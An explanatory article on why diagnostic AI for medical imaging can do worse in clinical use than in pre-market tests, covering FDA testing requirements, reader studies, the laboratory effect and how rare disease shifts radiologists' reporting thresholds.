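# The laboratory effect and automation bias: why diagnostic AI can do worse in the clinic than in tests

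## How diagnostic AI is tested before it is used on patients

Diagnostic AI is software that examines medical data, most often an image such as an X-ray or a mammogram, for signs of disease and produces a score, an alert or a mark on a suspicious spot. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether such a product may be sold and keeps a public list of those it has authorised. The list had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The list is incomplete because the agency finds products mainly by searching their public summaries for AI-related terms, as FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* explains. About three quarters of the entries are in radiology.

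Developers test diagnostic AI before selling it, usually on stored cases for which doctors have already established the correct diagnosis. The results are often good, but a product that passes its tests can still fail to improve diagnosis once clinicians use it. In *AI for Healthcare*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter describes the same pattern across medical AI and argues that test sets can filter out bad systems but cannot identify good ones. One of his examples is chatbots that answer patients' medical questions well when a simulated patient asks them but poorly when real people do, because they forget things and misunderstand. Many tests of diagnostic AI measure the software alone, although in practice a clinician usually looks at its output and then makes their own diagnosis.

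### Measures of accuracy

Suppose an AI examines 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have the disease.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI positive | 19 | 98 | 117 |
| AI negative | 1 | 882 | 883 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients who test positive, here 19 of 20, or 95%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients who test negative, here 882 of 980, or 90%. Prevalence is the share of all patients who have the disease, here 2%. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, here 19 of 117, or about 16%.

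The positive predictive value depends heavily on prevalence. If 200 of the 1,000 patients had the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 190 correct alarms and 80 false ones, for a positive predictive value of 70%.

Most diagnostic AI produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every threshold, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking.

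The AUC is convenient for comparing tests because a change in prevalence does not by itself change it. But the AUC covers all thresholds, and a clinician acts at only one. For this reason, FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance on testing computer-aided detection (CAD), recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity alongside the AUC. CAD software marks suspicious places on an image for a reader to inspect. The guidance also recommends basing sensitivity and specificity on an explicit clinical decision, such as whether to call a woman back after a mammogram.

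### From stored cases to patients

The least expensive way to test diagnostic AI is a standalone test, in which the developer runs the software on stored cases and compares its output with the true diagnoses. Clinicians don't use the output and patients' care isn't affected, so the test measures only the software's performance. A typical example is the test of BriefCase, a tool that alerts clinicians to chest X-rays with a suspected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). On 619 X-rays, BriefCase had a sensitivity of 94.2%, a specificity of 90.8% and an AUC of 0.969, according to *From X-Rays to AI*, a RAPS handbook on US radiology rules.

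Of those 619 X-rays, 139 (22%) showed a collapsed lung, a far higher share than in routine chest X-rays. Developers use case sets enriched with disease like this one because a natural sample would contain thousands of normal images for every few dozen diseased ones. The figures imply about 131 correct alerts and 44 false ones, so three in four alerts were right. At the 2% prevalence in the table above, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about one in six would be right.

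A high average can also hide poor performance on one group of cases. In *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner and machine-learning researcher Jared Dunnmon imagine a cancer detector with 95% sensitivity. If an aggressive subtype made up 5% of cancers, the detector could miss every case of it and still score 95%. They call this kind of hidden failure on an unlabelled group of cases hidden stratification. To detect it, they propose subset testing, in which experts label the clinically distinct groups and the developer measures accuracy on each. They found a real example in a chest X-ray model, whose AUC for collapsed lungs was more than 15% lower on images without a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The model therefore did worse on the patients who still needed a diagnosis. Subset testing is still done on stored images,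 with no clinician making decisions and no patient at risk.

The reader study is the stage of testing where clinicians first take part. A group of them, called readers, interpret selected cases with and without the AI, and the investigators compare the two sets of answers. Without this comparison, they couldn't tell whether the AI helps. The readers make the decisions, but no patient's care depends on them. In one reader study of MammoScreen, an AI for mammograms, radiologists' average AUC rose from 0.77 without the AI to 0.80 with it on standard digital images, and from 0.79 to 0.83 on three-dimensional mammograms, according to Innolitics' summary of the product's FDA clearance.

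The order in which readers see cases with and without the AI can affect its measured benefit. In a sequential design, each reader interprets a case alone and then immediately again with the AI's marks, which gives the aided reading extra time. Readers may also put less effort into the first reading because they know a second is coming, which would inflate the AI's apparent benefit. In a cross-over design, each reader interprets half the cases with the AI and half without it in the first session, then swaps the two halves in the second. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions to let memory of the images fade.

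Neither design reproduces clinical conditions. Reader studies nearly always use enriched sets, and some, which the FDA calls stress tests, also add unusually difficult cases. If the AI helps most with difficult cases, a stress test will show a larger benefit than ordinary patients would get. The FDA also warns that readers may notice how common disease is in the set and adjust, and may read differently because they know their answers won't affect anyone's treatment. It describes the retrospective reader study as a "possible surrogate" for a test in actual clinical conditions.

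A hospital can partly test a product by running it silently before using it in care. The AI processes each new case as it arrives, but clinicians do not see its output, so care is unchanged. The hospital later compares the output with the eventual diagnoses. This measures the software's accuracy on the hospital's own patients and scanners, at the actual prevalence of disease among those patients. It does not measure how the AI's advice would have affected clinicians' decisions.

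To learn how an AI affects care, researchers have to show its output to clinicians who are treating patients. A randomised trial uses chance to assign patients, or the clinicians who read their images, to care with or without the AI. Because the clinicians' decisions affect real patients, the trial can measure cancers found, unnecessary biopsies, delays and, if it is large and long enough, deaths.

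The main obstacle to a field test is the number of people it needs. If 5 in 1,000 people have a disease, a trial with 10,000 people in each arm will include only about 50 cases per arm. If the AI raises clinicians' sensitivity from 80% to 86%, they will find about 43 cases instead of 40, a difference that chance could easily produce or wipe out. The FDA guidance accepts that a field test may be impractical when a disease is very rare.

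Monitoring after release covers the largest number of patients. Clinicians use the AI's output in routine care, and the hospital or manufacturer tracks alerts, complaints and any errors that are discovered. Usually there is no group of clinicians working without the AI over the same period to compare with, and many errors are never discovered. The FDA raised the problem of undiscovered errors in April 2026, when it refused a request to exempt several kinds of radiology AI from review before sale. The petition had argued that radiologists would readily notice if a change made a product less safe. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency answered that the true state of disease may not be known until after the software has contributed to a misdiagnosis. With a screening mammogram, a doctor often cannot tell a correct alarm from a false one without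 a biopsy.

### What the FDA requires before sale

Nearly all AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. By July 2025, 1,195 of 1,247 listed devices (96%) had come this way, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. Developers must still test their devices, and for imaging software, federal rules specify what the tests must show.

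US regulators require the most from products that advise the reader about a finding. For software that helps a clinician judge whether a lesion is cancer, eCFR's *§ 892.2060 Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* requires the developer to supply results for the software on its own and to show that it improves readers' performance. Detection software, which marks places on an image, must also improve readers' performance, but the rule as reproduced by FindLaw allows testing by standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons or a reader study, "as applicable". According to the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), reader studies are typically the main evidence for AI that aids decisions in medical imaging.

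Triage software moves urgent scans up the queue, and its developer has to prove less. The rule for this software, also on FindLaw, requires results from testing it on its own and evidence that it triages effectively, such as a shorter wait before a clinician opens the scan, but not proof that anyone reads the scan better.

All of these rules require a form of subset testing, with enough cases from each clinically important subset to estimate performance in it. But under the 2022 guidance on detection software, a reader study need not be large enough to give a statistically significant result for a subset unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that subset, and an estimate from a few dozen cases can be very imprecise.

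None of the rules requires silent running or a randomised trial, and few manufacturers volunteer one. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 had a link to a registered prospective trial, meaning one that enrols patients and follows them forward, and 3 had evidence on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The count may be somewhat low because it depends on someone having recorded the link between a trial and a product, but even if the true number were several times higher, most of the devices would still have no such trial.

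Products built on generative AI may eventually be reviewed differently. The FDA had authorised none by September 2026. In a discussion paper, the FDA (2026) suggested a possible two-step review for them, in which the software would first undergo benchmark tests and then "clinical confirmation" that it performs as intended. The agency is seeking comments on the idea and has not yet adopted it as policy.

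### Three meanings of clinical underperformance

People who say that an AI underperformed in the clinic may be making any of three comparisons, and the evidence for each is different. Suppose that in testing, the AI alone found 90 of every 100 cancers, unaided readers found 80, and readers with the AI found 88. From these results, we would expect readers in the clinic to find 8 more of every 100 cancers when they use the AI.

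One comparison is between the AI's performance in the clinic and its performance in the test. If the software now finds 82 cancers in 100, its own accuracy has dropped, perhaps because the patients or the scanners differ from those in the test set. Silent running is enough to detect the drop.

Another comparison is between how much the AI helps clinicians at work and how much the test predicted it would. Suppose readers in the test found 80 cancers in 100 without the AI and 88 with it, while clinicians at work find 84 without it and 86 with it. The gain at work is 2 instead of the predicted 8, though patients are still slightly better off and the software may be exactly as accurate as before. Both clinic figures are needed to measure this gain. Comparing the 86 with the test's 80 would give a gain of 6, but 4 of those 6 come from clinicians doing better at work than in the study, even without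 the AI.

For patients, the most important comparison is between clinicians using the AI and the same clinicians working without it. If they find 84 cancers unaided and 81 with the AI, using it leads them to find three fewer cancers, however well it did in testing. All three comparisons apply to specificity as well, since a clinician who called every patient back would miss no cancers.

Diagnostic AI underperforms in the clinic when its own accuracy drops, when it helps clinicians less than the test predicted, or when clinicians using it get worse results than unaided clinicians. If the AI becomes less accurate, clinicians may still benefit as much as predicted because they catch its extra errors. They may also benefit less than predicted from an AI that is as accurate as it was in the test, because they ignore its correct prompts.

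Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon recommend subset testing, but they say it cannot assess two causes of diagnostic AI doing worse in the clinic than in tests. The first is the laboratory effect, the difference between how readers perform in a study and how they perform on comparable cases at work. The second is automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice, or the lack of it, instead of checking the evidence oneself. If they are right, a developer could test an AI on every important subset, find no weakness, and still sell a product that doesn't make clinicians better at diagnosis.

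## The laboratory effect: the same readers and images, with different results

To measure the laboratory effect directly, researchers need the same readers to interpret the same images twice, once while caring for patients and once in a study. In *The "Laboratory" Effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) did this with nine experienced radiologists and screening mammograms, which check women without symptoms for breast cancer. Each radiologist re-read mammograms they had read in the clinic, mixed with a common set that none of the nine had seen there. Both sets were enriched. The investigators then compared each study decision on whether to recall a woman for further tests with the decision in her clinical record.

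The radiologists performed better in the clinic than in the laboratory (P = .035). If the setting made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time. The radiologists also differed less from one another in the clinic (P < .01). Gur and colleagues concluded that a laboratory study may misrepresent both how well radiologists perform at work and how much they vary.

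### An experiment with the opposite result

Five years later, an Australian experiment suggested otherwise. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, recruited ten expert readers from the public screening programme in New South Wales and gave each a set of 200 mammograms from their own previous five years of reporting. Five read their set twice, at least four months apart, once at their usual workplace and once in a laboratory with similar equipment. Both times they could see the women's earlier mammograms. The other five read their sets in the laboratory without the earlier images.

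Readers scored each case from 1 (return to routine screening) to 4 (malignant), and the investigators used Kendall's W, where 1 is perfect agreement, to measure how closely the test scores matched the clinical ones. W was 0.72 for the workplace test, 0.73 for the laboratory test with earlier mammograms and 0.69 for the laboratory test without them. As a baseline, five more experts read one of the sets twice under identical conditions, and their W was 0.77. When W compares only two readings, unrelated scores give about 0.5, so 0.73 corresponds to a rank correlation of roughly 0.46 and 0.77 to roughly 0.54. Readers' answers changed a good deal when they repeated a test, and only a little more when they moved from the clinic to a test.

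Accuracy tended to be higher in the test. On a measure similar to the AUC but scored for each breast, four of the 15 comparisons showed a statistically significant improvement over the clinic and none showed a significant decline. Median sensitivity was also consistently higher in the test, though not significantly, and specificity barely differed.

Soh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found better performance in the clinic because readers had more information there. The radiologists in the 2008 study had CAD in the clinic but not in the laboratory. In another study, described below, readers in the clinic could use ultrasound and magnified views that weren't available in the test. If this is right, part of the gap that Gur and colleagues found comes from the difference between reading with and without CAD, and that part is little evidence of how readers behave in a study. But this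 explanation requires that CAD helped those radiologists in the clinic. It also doesn't explain why the Australian readers did better in the test instead of equally well.

### How the choice of cases can imitate the effect

The Australian investigators' choice of cases could by itself have produced the better test results. They aimed to give each reader 10 cancers the reader had caught, 10 the reader had missed but colleagues had caught, 20 false alarms, and 160 normal mammograms the reader had correctly cleared. On such a set, the reader's clinical sensitivity is 10 out of 20, or 50%, no matter how good the reader is.

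Suppose a reader has an 80% chance of catching any cancer on any reading. If the reader read the set again with the same skill and care, they would catch about 16 of the 20 cancers, and sensitivity would appear to rise from 50% to 80%. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Cancers that a reader missed are probably harder to see than most, so the real rise would be smaller, but some improvement is almost inevitable.

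The baseline group doesn't rule this out, because the set those five experts read contained another reader's mistakes, not their own. They found a median of 70% of its cancers in both sessions, whereas the set was built so that the original reader had found 50% in the clinic. Regression to the mean would produce such a difference, but the five were also reading under test conditions, so a laboratory effect could have contributed.

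The bias would reverse if a set consisted mostly of cancers that the reader caught at work, because clinical sensitivity on that set would be near 100% and laboratory sensitivity could hardly be higher. How much of the 2008 result reflects the setting therefore depends partly on how many of the radiologists' own clinical errors were included in their sets. Investigators can avoid the problem by adding cancers whether or not the reader originally caught them, but they then have to know about the missed ones, and some of those are found only at a later screening or when a woman develops symptoms.

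A larger American comparison has the same weakness. In *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance in Clinical Practice*, Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017) gave 83 radiologists test sets of about 110 mammograms and compared their answers with the original clinical readings of the same images. Other radiologists had made 80% of those clinical readings, so the study mostly compared different readers. Sensitivity was about the same in both settings, at 72% to 83% across the five test sets and 73% to 83% in the clinic. Specificity was higher in the test (62% to 69%) than in the clinic (47% to 62%), though the difference was clearly significant for only two of the sets.

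In ordinary practice, the participating radiologists had an average specificity of 91%. Specificity was much lower in the original clinical readings of the test images, which suggests that the test sets contained an unusually large share of healthy women whom the original readers had recalled. New readers would clear some of those women in any setting. Miglioretti and colleagues also note that their radiologists read digitised films on personal computers, which may have made both cancers and harmless abnormalities harder to see.

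### Whether test scores predict clinical performance

A test that misstates readers' accuracy might still rank them correctly. In *Methods for Evaluating Mammography Imaging Techniques*, Rutter (2000) described how she and Stephen Taplin checked this for 27 mammogram readers at a health plan in Washington state. They compared the readers' clinical results over several years with their results on a test of 113 mammograms, 30 of them from women with cancer. The clinical and test images were different.

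Their statistical model estimated a reader's ability to tell which women had cancer separately from the reader's general readiness to recall women. Ability in the test had essentially no correlation with ability in the clinic (−0.025), but the 95% credible interval ran from −0.484 to 0.447, so the data are compatible with a moderate correlation in either direction. Readers had seen an average of only 15 cancers each in the clinic, and one reader had seen only one. For a reader with a true sensitivity of 80%, a measurement based on 15 cancers has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so chance alone could substantially change how readers rank.

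Miglioretti and colleagues studied more radiologists and still found weak correlations between performance on the test and in the clinic, 0.15 for sensitivity and 0.14 for specificity, neither significant. The correlation for sensitivity reached 0.46 on the test sets with fewer and more subtle cancers, but was close to zero on the sets with 30 cancers.

The weak correlations suggest that investigators can't correct for the laboratory effect with a single adjustment, although some of the weakness must come from measurement noise. A single adjustment would work if a study raised or lowered every reader's performance by the same amount, which would leave their ranking unchanged.

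### Possible causes

A study differs from clinical work in several ways that could affect readers, not all in the same direction. Most obviously, readers in a study know their answers have no consequences for a patient, as Rutter and Taplin note. They may search less thoroughly, which would make them less accurate overall, or they may need more or less suspicion than usual before recalling a woman, which would trade sensitivity against specificity. The 27 readers in Washington state were slightly more inclined to recall women in clinical work than in the test, even though 27% of the test cases had cancer and only about 0.8% of the clinical ones did. This might mean that real consequences make readers more cautious about sending women home, but chance could explain the difference, and the two sets of images were not comparable.

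Readers in a study also know that someone will mark their answers, which could make them more careful than usual. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing Reader Performance in Radiology, an Imperfect Science*, listed close scrutiny by evaluators among the conditions that can make test results unrepresentative. Readers in the 2013 experiment did not know its specific aims or the make-up of their sets, but they had agreed to take part in a study, and the investigators could not rule out scrutiny as a reason for the higher sensitivity. Scrutiny and the lack of consequences may offset each other, so both could affect readers even in an experiment that finds no overall difference.

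Where readers take a test seems to matter little. In the Australian experiment, their agreement with the clinical readings was almost the same at their workplace as in the laboratory. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 562 readings of mammogram test sets by 335 Australian radiologists and found no significant overall difference between those who took the tests at workshops and those who took them at their own clinics. Both groups knew they were taking a test, so this comparison could not detect an effect of being tested.

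Missing information has better support as a cause. In the Washington test, 38% of the women had no earlier mammogram available, and readers received no other clinical information. The Australian test scores differed most from the clinical scores when readers had no earlier images (P < .001), although a different group of five readers took that version of the test. Earlier mammograms help a reader judge whether an odd-looking area is new or has been unchanged for years. According to *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection of Different Breast Cancer Lesion Types*, most previous studies found that earlier images reduce false alarms without affecting how many cancers readers find. Leaving them out of a study should therefore lower specificity more than sensitivity.

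Readers in laboratory studies often give simpler answers than a clinical report requires. The American radiologists in the 2017 comparison, for example, recorded only the most significant finding on each mammogram. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *Binary and Multi-category Ratings in a Laboratory Observer Performance Study*, tested whether the form of the answer matters. They found that yes-or-no decisions and a near-continuous rating scale gave consistent sensitivity and specificity. Simplified answers are therefore unlikely to explain a large laboratory effect, though the study compared two laboratory formats and did not include a full clinical report.

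At work, readers may also have to keep their recall rate down. Australian standards suggest recalling no more than 10% of women at their first screening and 5% at later ones. Without that limit in a study, readers might recall more women and so catch more cancers. Soh and colleagues considered this explanation for their results, but specificity should then have fallen during the test, and they did not see a fall.

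The remaining possible explanation is the enriched case set itself. Readers miss more disease when it is rare, which is called the prevalence effect. Evans and colleagues found this in radiologists when they placed known cancers among routine cases. The effect would make readers more sensitive in an enriched study, where disease is more common, than at work.

### What the effect does to an AI's measured benefit

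A reader study reports the benefit of AI as the difference between readers' sensitivity with and without it. A laboratory effect that lowers readers' sensitivity usually changes this difference, because readers who miss more cancers leave more for the AI to catch. The difference would stay the same if the effect lowered both sensitivities equally, for example by five points each.

A simple model makes this clearer. Let *s* be the unaided reader's sensitivity. Let *p* be the chance that, when the reader would have missed a cancer, the AI marks it and the reader acts on the mark. If the reader never abandons a correct finding because of the AI, then

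gain in sensitivity = *p* × (1 − *s*).

Suppose *p* is 0.4 and the unaided reader finds 80% of cancers in the clinic. The AI then adds 8 percentage points. The table shows what a reader study would measure if the laboratory made the same reader less or more careful.

| | Unaided sensitivity | Sensitivity with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study, less careful reader | 70% | 82% | 12 points |
| Clinical work | 80% | 88% | 8 points |
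| Study, more vigilant reader | 90% | 94% | 4 points |

The study exaggerates the AI's benefit if the laboratory weakens the unaided reader, as the 2008 results suggest, and understates it if the laboratory makes the reader more vigilant, as the Australian results might suggest. An understated benefit may go undetected, since a gain of 4 points is much harder to distinguish from chance than a gain of 8. A wide spread between readers also makes a gain harder to detect, because the average is less precise, and Gur and colleagues found a wider spread in the laboratory than in the clinic.

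The same applies to false alarms. An AI can reduce them if its low scores lead a reader not to recall some healthy women. Readers who can't see earlier mammograms raise more false alarms, so the AI has more to prevent. If the AI analyses only the current images, withholding the earlier ones handicaps the reader but not the AI. Some of the benefit measured in such a study would disappear in a clinic where the reader can look at last year's mammogram.

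The laboratory can also change *p*. With plenty of time and an investigator checking their answers, readers may properly examine every mark, but at work they may dismiss many. In the model, a vigilant reader with an unaided sensitivity of 90% who acts on twice as many of the useful marks (*p* = 0.8) would gain 8 points, the same as the reader at work. The study's prediction of the benefit would then be correct, even though its estimates of unaided sensitivity and of the reader's response to the AI were both wrong. In a clinic where readers still found 80% of cancers unaided but *p* was only 0.2, the gain would be 4 points, half of what the study predicted.

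The laboratory effect also affects studies that compare an AI with readers instead of giving it to them. Health Imaging's *AI proves a qualified second reader for screening mammography* describes a British study in which an AI matched the average of 552 readers on 120 challenging cases, with a sensitivity of about 90% and a specificity of about 76% for both. The AI would score the same on these cases in any setting, but the readers were tested in a laboratory. They might have done better at work, or worse if the test made them unusually vigilant. The tie could therefore overstate or understate the AI's performance relative to the readers it would assist or replace.

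### How the effect differs from a change of patients or scanners

An AI can also do worse in the clinic because the images there are different. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) reports that when X-ray exposure rose by one standard deviation, the specificity of a combination of AI models fell by 4.5%, while radiologists' specificity did not change significantly. When the machine compressed the breast more firmly, radiologists' specificity fell by 1.3% and the AI's did not change significantly. A hospital whose scanners use higher exposures than those in the test set could therefore get more false alarms from the software, whatever its radiologists do. Silent running would reveal this problem but not a laboratory effect, which changes only what readers do with the image and the AI's score.

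A change of patients is easier to confuse with the laboratory effect because it alters readers' results as well as the software's. The radiologists in the 2017 comparison had an average sensitivity of 87% and specificity of 91% in ordinary practice, but only 69% and 74% on the test sets. These gaps are much larger than any laboratory effect found by having readers interpret the same images twice, but the test sets contained many difficult cases, and the investigators scored the test against experts' recall decisions and the clinical readings against later cancer diagnoses. The original clinical readings of the same images, judged by the same standard, were no more sensitive than the test readings and were less specific.

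## How rare disease changes what readers report

About three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer, but in a reader study the share may be a quarter or a half. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on uncertain evidence, explains why this difference could change readers' answers. It distinguishes between how well a reader can tell disease from health and how much evidence the reader needs before reporting disease.

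### Ability and willingness to report

In the simplest version of the theory, we treat the reader's impression of how suspicious each image looks as a number. The numbers for healthy women form a bell curve, and those for women with cancer form another of the same width, centred higher. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is called *d′* ("d-prime") and measures the reader's ability to tell the two groups apart. Because the curves overlap, some healthy breasts look more suspicious than some cancers. The reader sets a threshold and reports every case above it. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms and more misses but leaves *d′* unchanged.

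Researchers can estimate both quantities from a reader's results. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, use the standard formulas:

*d′* = z(sensitivity) − z(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(sensitivity) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, and *c* is the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the two centres. The value of *c* is positive when the reader is reluctant to report disease and negative when the reader reports it readily.

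The best threshold depends on the prevalence, *p*, and on the costs of the two kinds of error. Let the likelihood ratio be how many times more probable an impression is if the woman has cancer than if she is healthy. After seeing the image, the odds that she has cancer are the likelihood ratio times *p*/(1 − *p*). Reporting the case has the lower expected cost when those odds are higher than the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Rearranged, the rule is to report when

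likelihood ratio > (1 − *p*)/*p* × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

At a prevalence of 0.5, the first factor is 1. At 0.005, it is 199, so the evidence has to be 199 times as strong, whatever the costs are. If a miss is 100 times as costly as a false alarm, the required likelihood ratio is 0.01 in the half-diseased set and 1.99 in screening. For a reader with a *d′* of 2, the best thresholds would give these results:

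| Prevalence | Required likelihood ratio | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01 | over 99.9% | 10% | 0.92 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 74% | 91% | 0.92 |

The reader is equally able in both rows. In screening, this reader misses a quarter of the cancers but is still making the best decisions given the assumed harms, because the other threshold would mean recalling nine in ten healthy women. Missing more cancers at low prevalence is therefore not necessarily a sign of carelessness. Whether readers' actual thresholds are too strict depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with an unnecessary recall, which the theory does not specify.

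### Experiments with rare targets

Psychologists have studied the prevalence effect mostly with volunteers, because an experiment needs thousands of images to include even a few dozen rare targets. In the best-known experiment, *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), untrained volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022). False alarms became less common as targets became rarer, as a stricter threshold would produce. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) reports that in later work, when targets were very common, people missed a smaller share of them and raised more false alarms.

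Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, offered the less worrying explanation that people who answer "no" hundreds of times in a row start to press the key too quickly. Many of the misses disappeared when the volunteers could correct their last answer. But haste can't explain all the misses, since Kunar cites several later experiments in which people still missed rare targets more often after the investigators had removed such slips.

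People may also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. Kunar describes an eye-tracking experiment in which volunteers made fewer eye movements at low prevalence and more often failed to look at the target. Unlike raising the threshold for reporting, stopping early should reduce *d′*. A reader who never looked at a tumour won't report it, however willing they are to report what they did see.

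The combined evidence suggests that low prevalence mainly makes people's threshold for reporting a finding stricter. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a prevalence of 1–30% and one of 40–60%. Thresholds were stricter at low prevalence by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), a very large effect. Ability, measured by *d′*, showed no reliable change (difference 0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). The size of the threshold shift is less certain than its interval suggests, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

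The shift was also larger when volunteers learned after every image whether they had been right. Clinicians rarely get such feedback, so Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory experiments may exaggerate the effect.

Lyu and colleagues tested this with 21 medical professionals, mostly laboratory technologists, and 25 novices. Both groups judged whether pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, abnormal cells that often indicate leukaemia. The share of blasts fell from 50% to 20% partway through, and nobody told the participants. With feedback after each answer, both groups became stricter about calling a cell a blast, the professionals less so than the novices. Without feedback, neither group's threshold changed reliably.

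Radiologists know without feedback that cancer is rare in screening, so they may well use a strict threshold for reporting it at work. Whether they do the same in a reader study is an open question. If nobody tells them that the set is enriched with cancer cases, they may keep their clinical threshold for some time, and the study would then show a smaller prevalence effect than its case mix suggests.

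The effect of rarity also depends on what counts as the target. Cancer may be present on 0.5% of screening images, but findings suspicious enough for further tests are present on 5–10%, according to *How one block of trials influences the next*. A radiologist who recalls one woman in 15 therefore answers "yes" much more often than cancer occurs. But any particular sign of cancer may be much rarer than cancer. Players of a baggage-screening game found 27% of the items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, against 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

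### Known cancers among routine mammograms

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. They added 100 mammograms to the routine screening work of a large academic hospital. Fifty showed a cancer, and 50 came from women who had stayed free of cancer for at least two years. An earlier reader had called some of the cancer images normal, though the tumour was visible in hindsight. The researchers gave the cases fictitious names and records and added them slowly over nine months, so that the share of cancers rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported noticing an added case.

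Nine months after the last case, six of the 14 readers reviewed all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

| | Routine screening (about 1% cancer) | Laboratory (50% cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women recalled | 20% | 27% |

The difference in misses was statistically significant (P < .005), but the difference in false alarms was not. Of the 15 cancers missed in routine screening, all six laboratory readers found the same seven, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader. The investigators did not select cases by how the radiologists had read them in either setting, so the choice of cases can't have produced this result in the way it could have in the Australian experiment.

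The clinical figure is imprecise, however. In routine work, only one radiologist read each case, so the 30% comes from 50 readings, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 44%. The investigators could not control who read which cases, so they treated the whole practice as a single reader. The six laboratory readers made 41% of the clinical readings, and an analysis of only those readings showed the same pattern, though with less statistical power.

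The more serious difficulty is that the two settings differed in other ways. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that they would ideally have compared high and low prevalence "under conditions that differed only in prevalence", but they considered this impossible. Radiologists would notice at once if even 10% of their screening cases had cancer, and a laboratory session at 1% prevalence would require thousands of normal mammograms. The laboratory readers saw more cancer, but they also knew they were in a study and that their answers would not affect anyone's care. The investigators doubt that motivation explains the result, since they would expect radiologists to try harder for apparently real patients. They don't rule out that readers searched more carefully because they knew someone would check their answers.

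The published rates can be used to estimate roughly how much of the gap a change in threshold could explain. They imply a *d′* of 1.37 in the clinic and 1.79 in the laboratory. A reader with the clinical *d′* who became willing to recall 27% of healthy women would still miss about 23% of the cancers. On these figures, the change in threshold accounts for about 7 of the 18 percentage points, and readers' better ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue in the laboratory accounts for the other 11. Longer searches or closer attention could explain that better ability. But the clinical false-alarm rate is based on only 10 recalls among 50 healthy women. If the true rate was 11%, which is consistent with the data, *d′* was nearly the same in both settings and the threshold could explain almost the whole gap.

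Gur and colleagues' 2008 comparison found the opposite, with radiologists performing better in the clinic than in the laboratory, so enrichment is evidently not the only difference that matters between the settings. The experiment by Evans and colleagues is good evidence that radiologists can miss many more cancers at work than in a study, but weaker evidence that the rarity of cancer is the reason.

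### Why the AUC can stay the same

An earlier laboratory experiment seemed to show no prevalence effect in radiology. In 2003, Gur and colleagues had 14 readers look for lung nodules, collapsed lungs and interstitial disease (a disease of the lung tissue) at five levels of prevalence. The prevalence of nodules, for example, ranged from 2% to 21% of cases. The readers' AUC did not change significantly.

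The *Receiver operator characteristic analysis primer* explains that a change in the reader's threshold alone does not affect the AUC, because the reader still ranks the cases in the same order. Gur's team measured that ranking, while Evans and colleagues counted recall decisions, which depend on the threshold, so the two results are compatible.

Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007) reanalysed the 2003 data in *The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* and found that prevalence had affected readers' confidence ratings after all. For nodules, the average rating rose from 15.4 at the highest prevalence to 20.1 at the lowest for healthy cases, and from 52.6 to 57.6 for diseased cases. Both averages rose by about five points, so the gap between them hardly changed, and readers could separate the two groups about as well at either prevalence.

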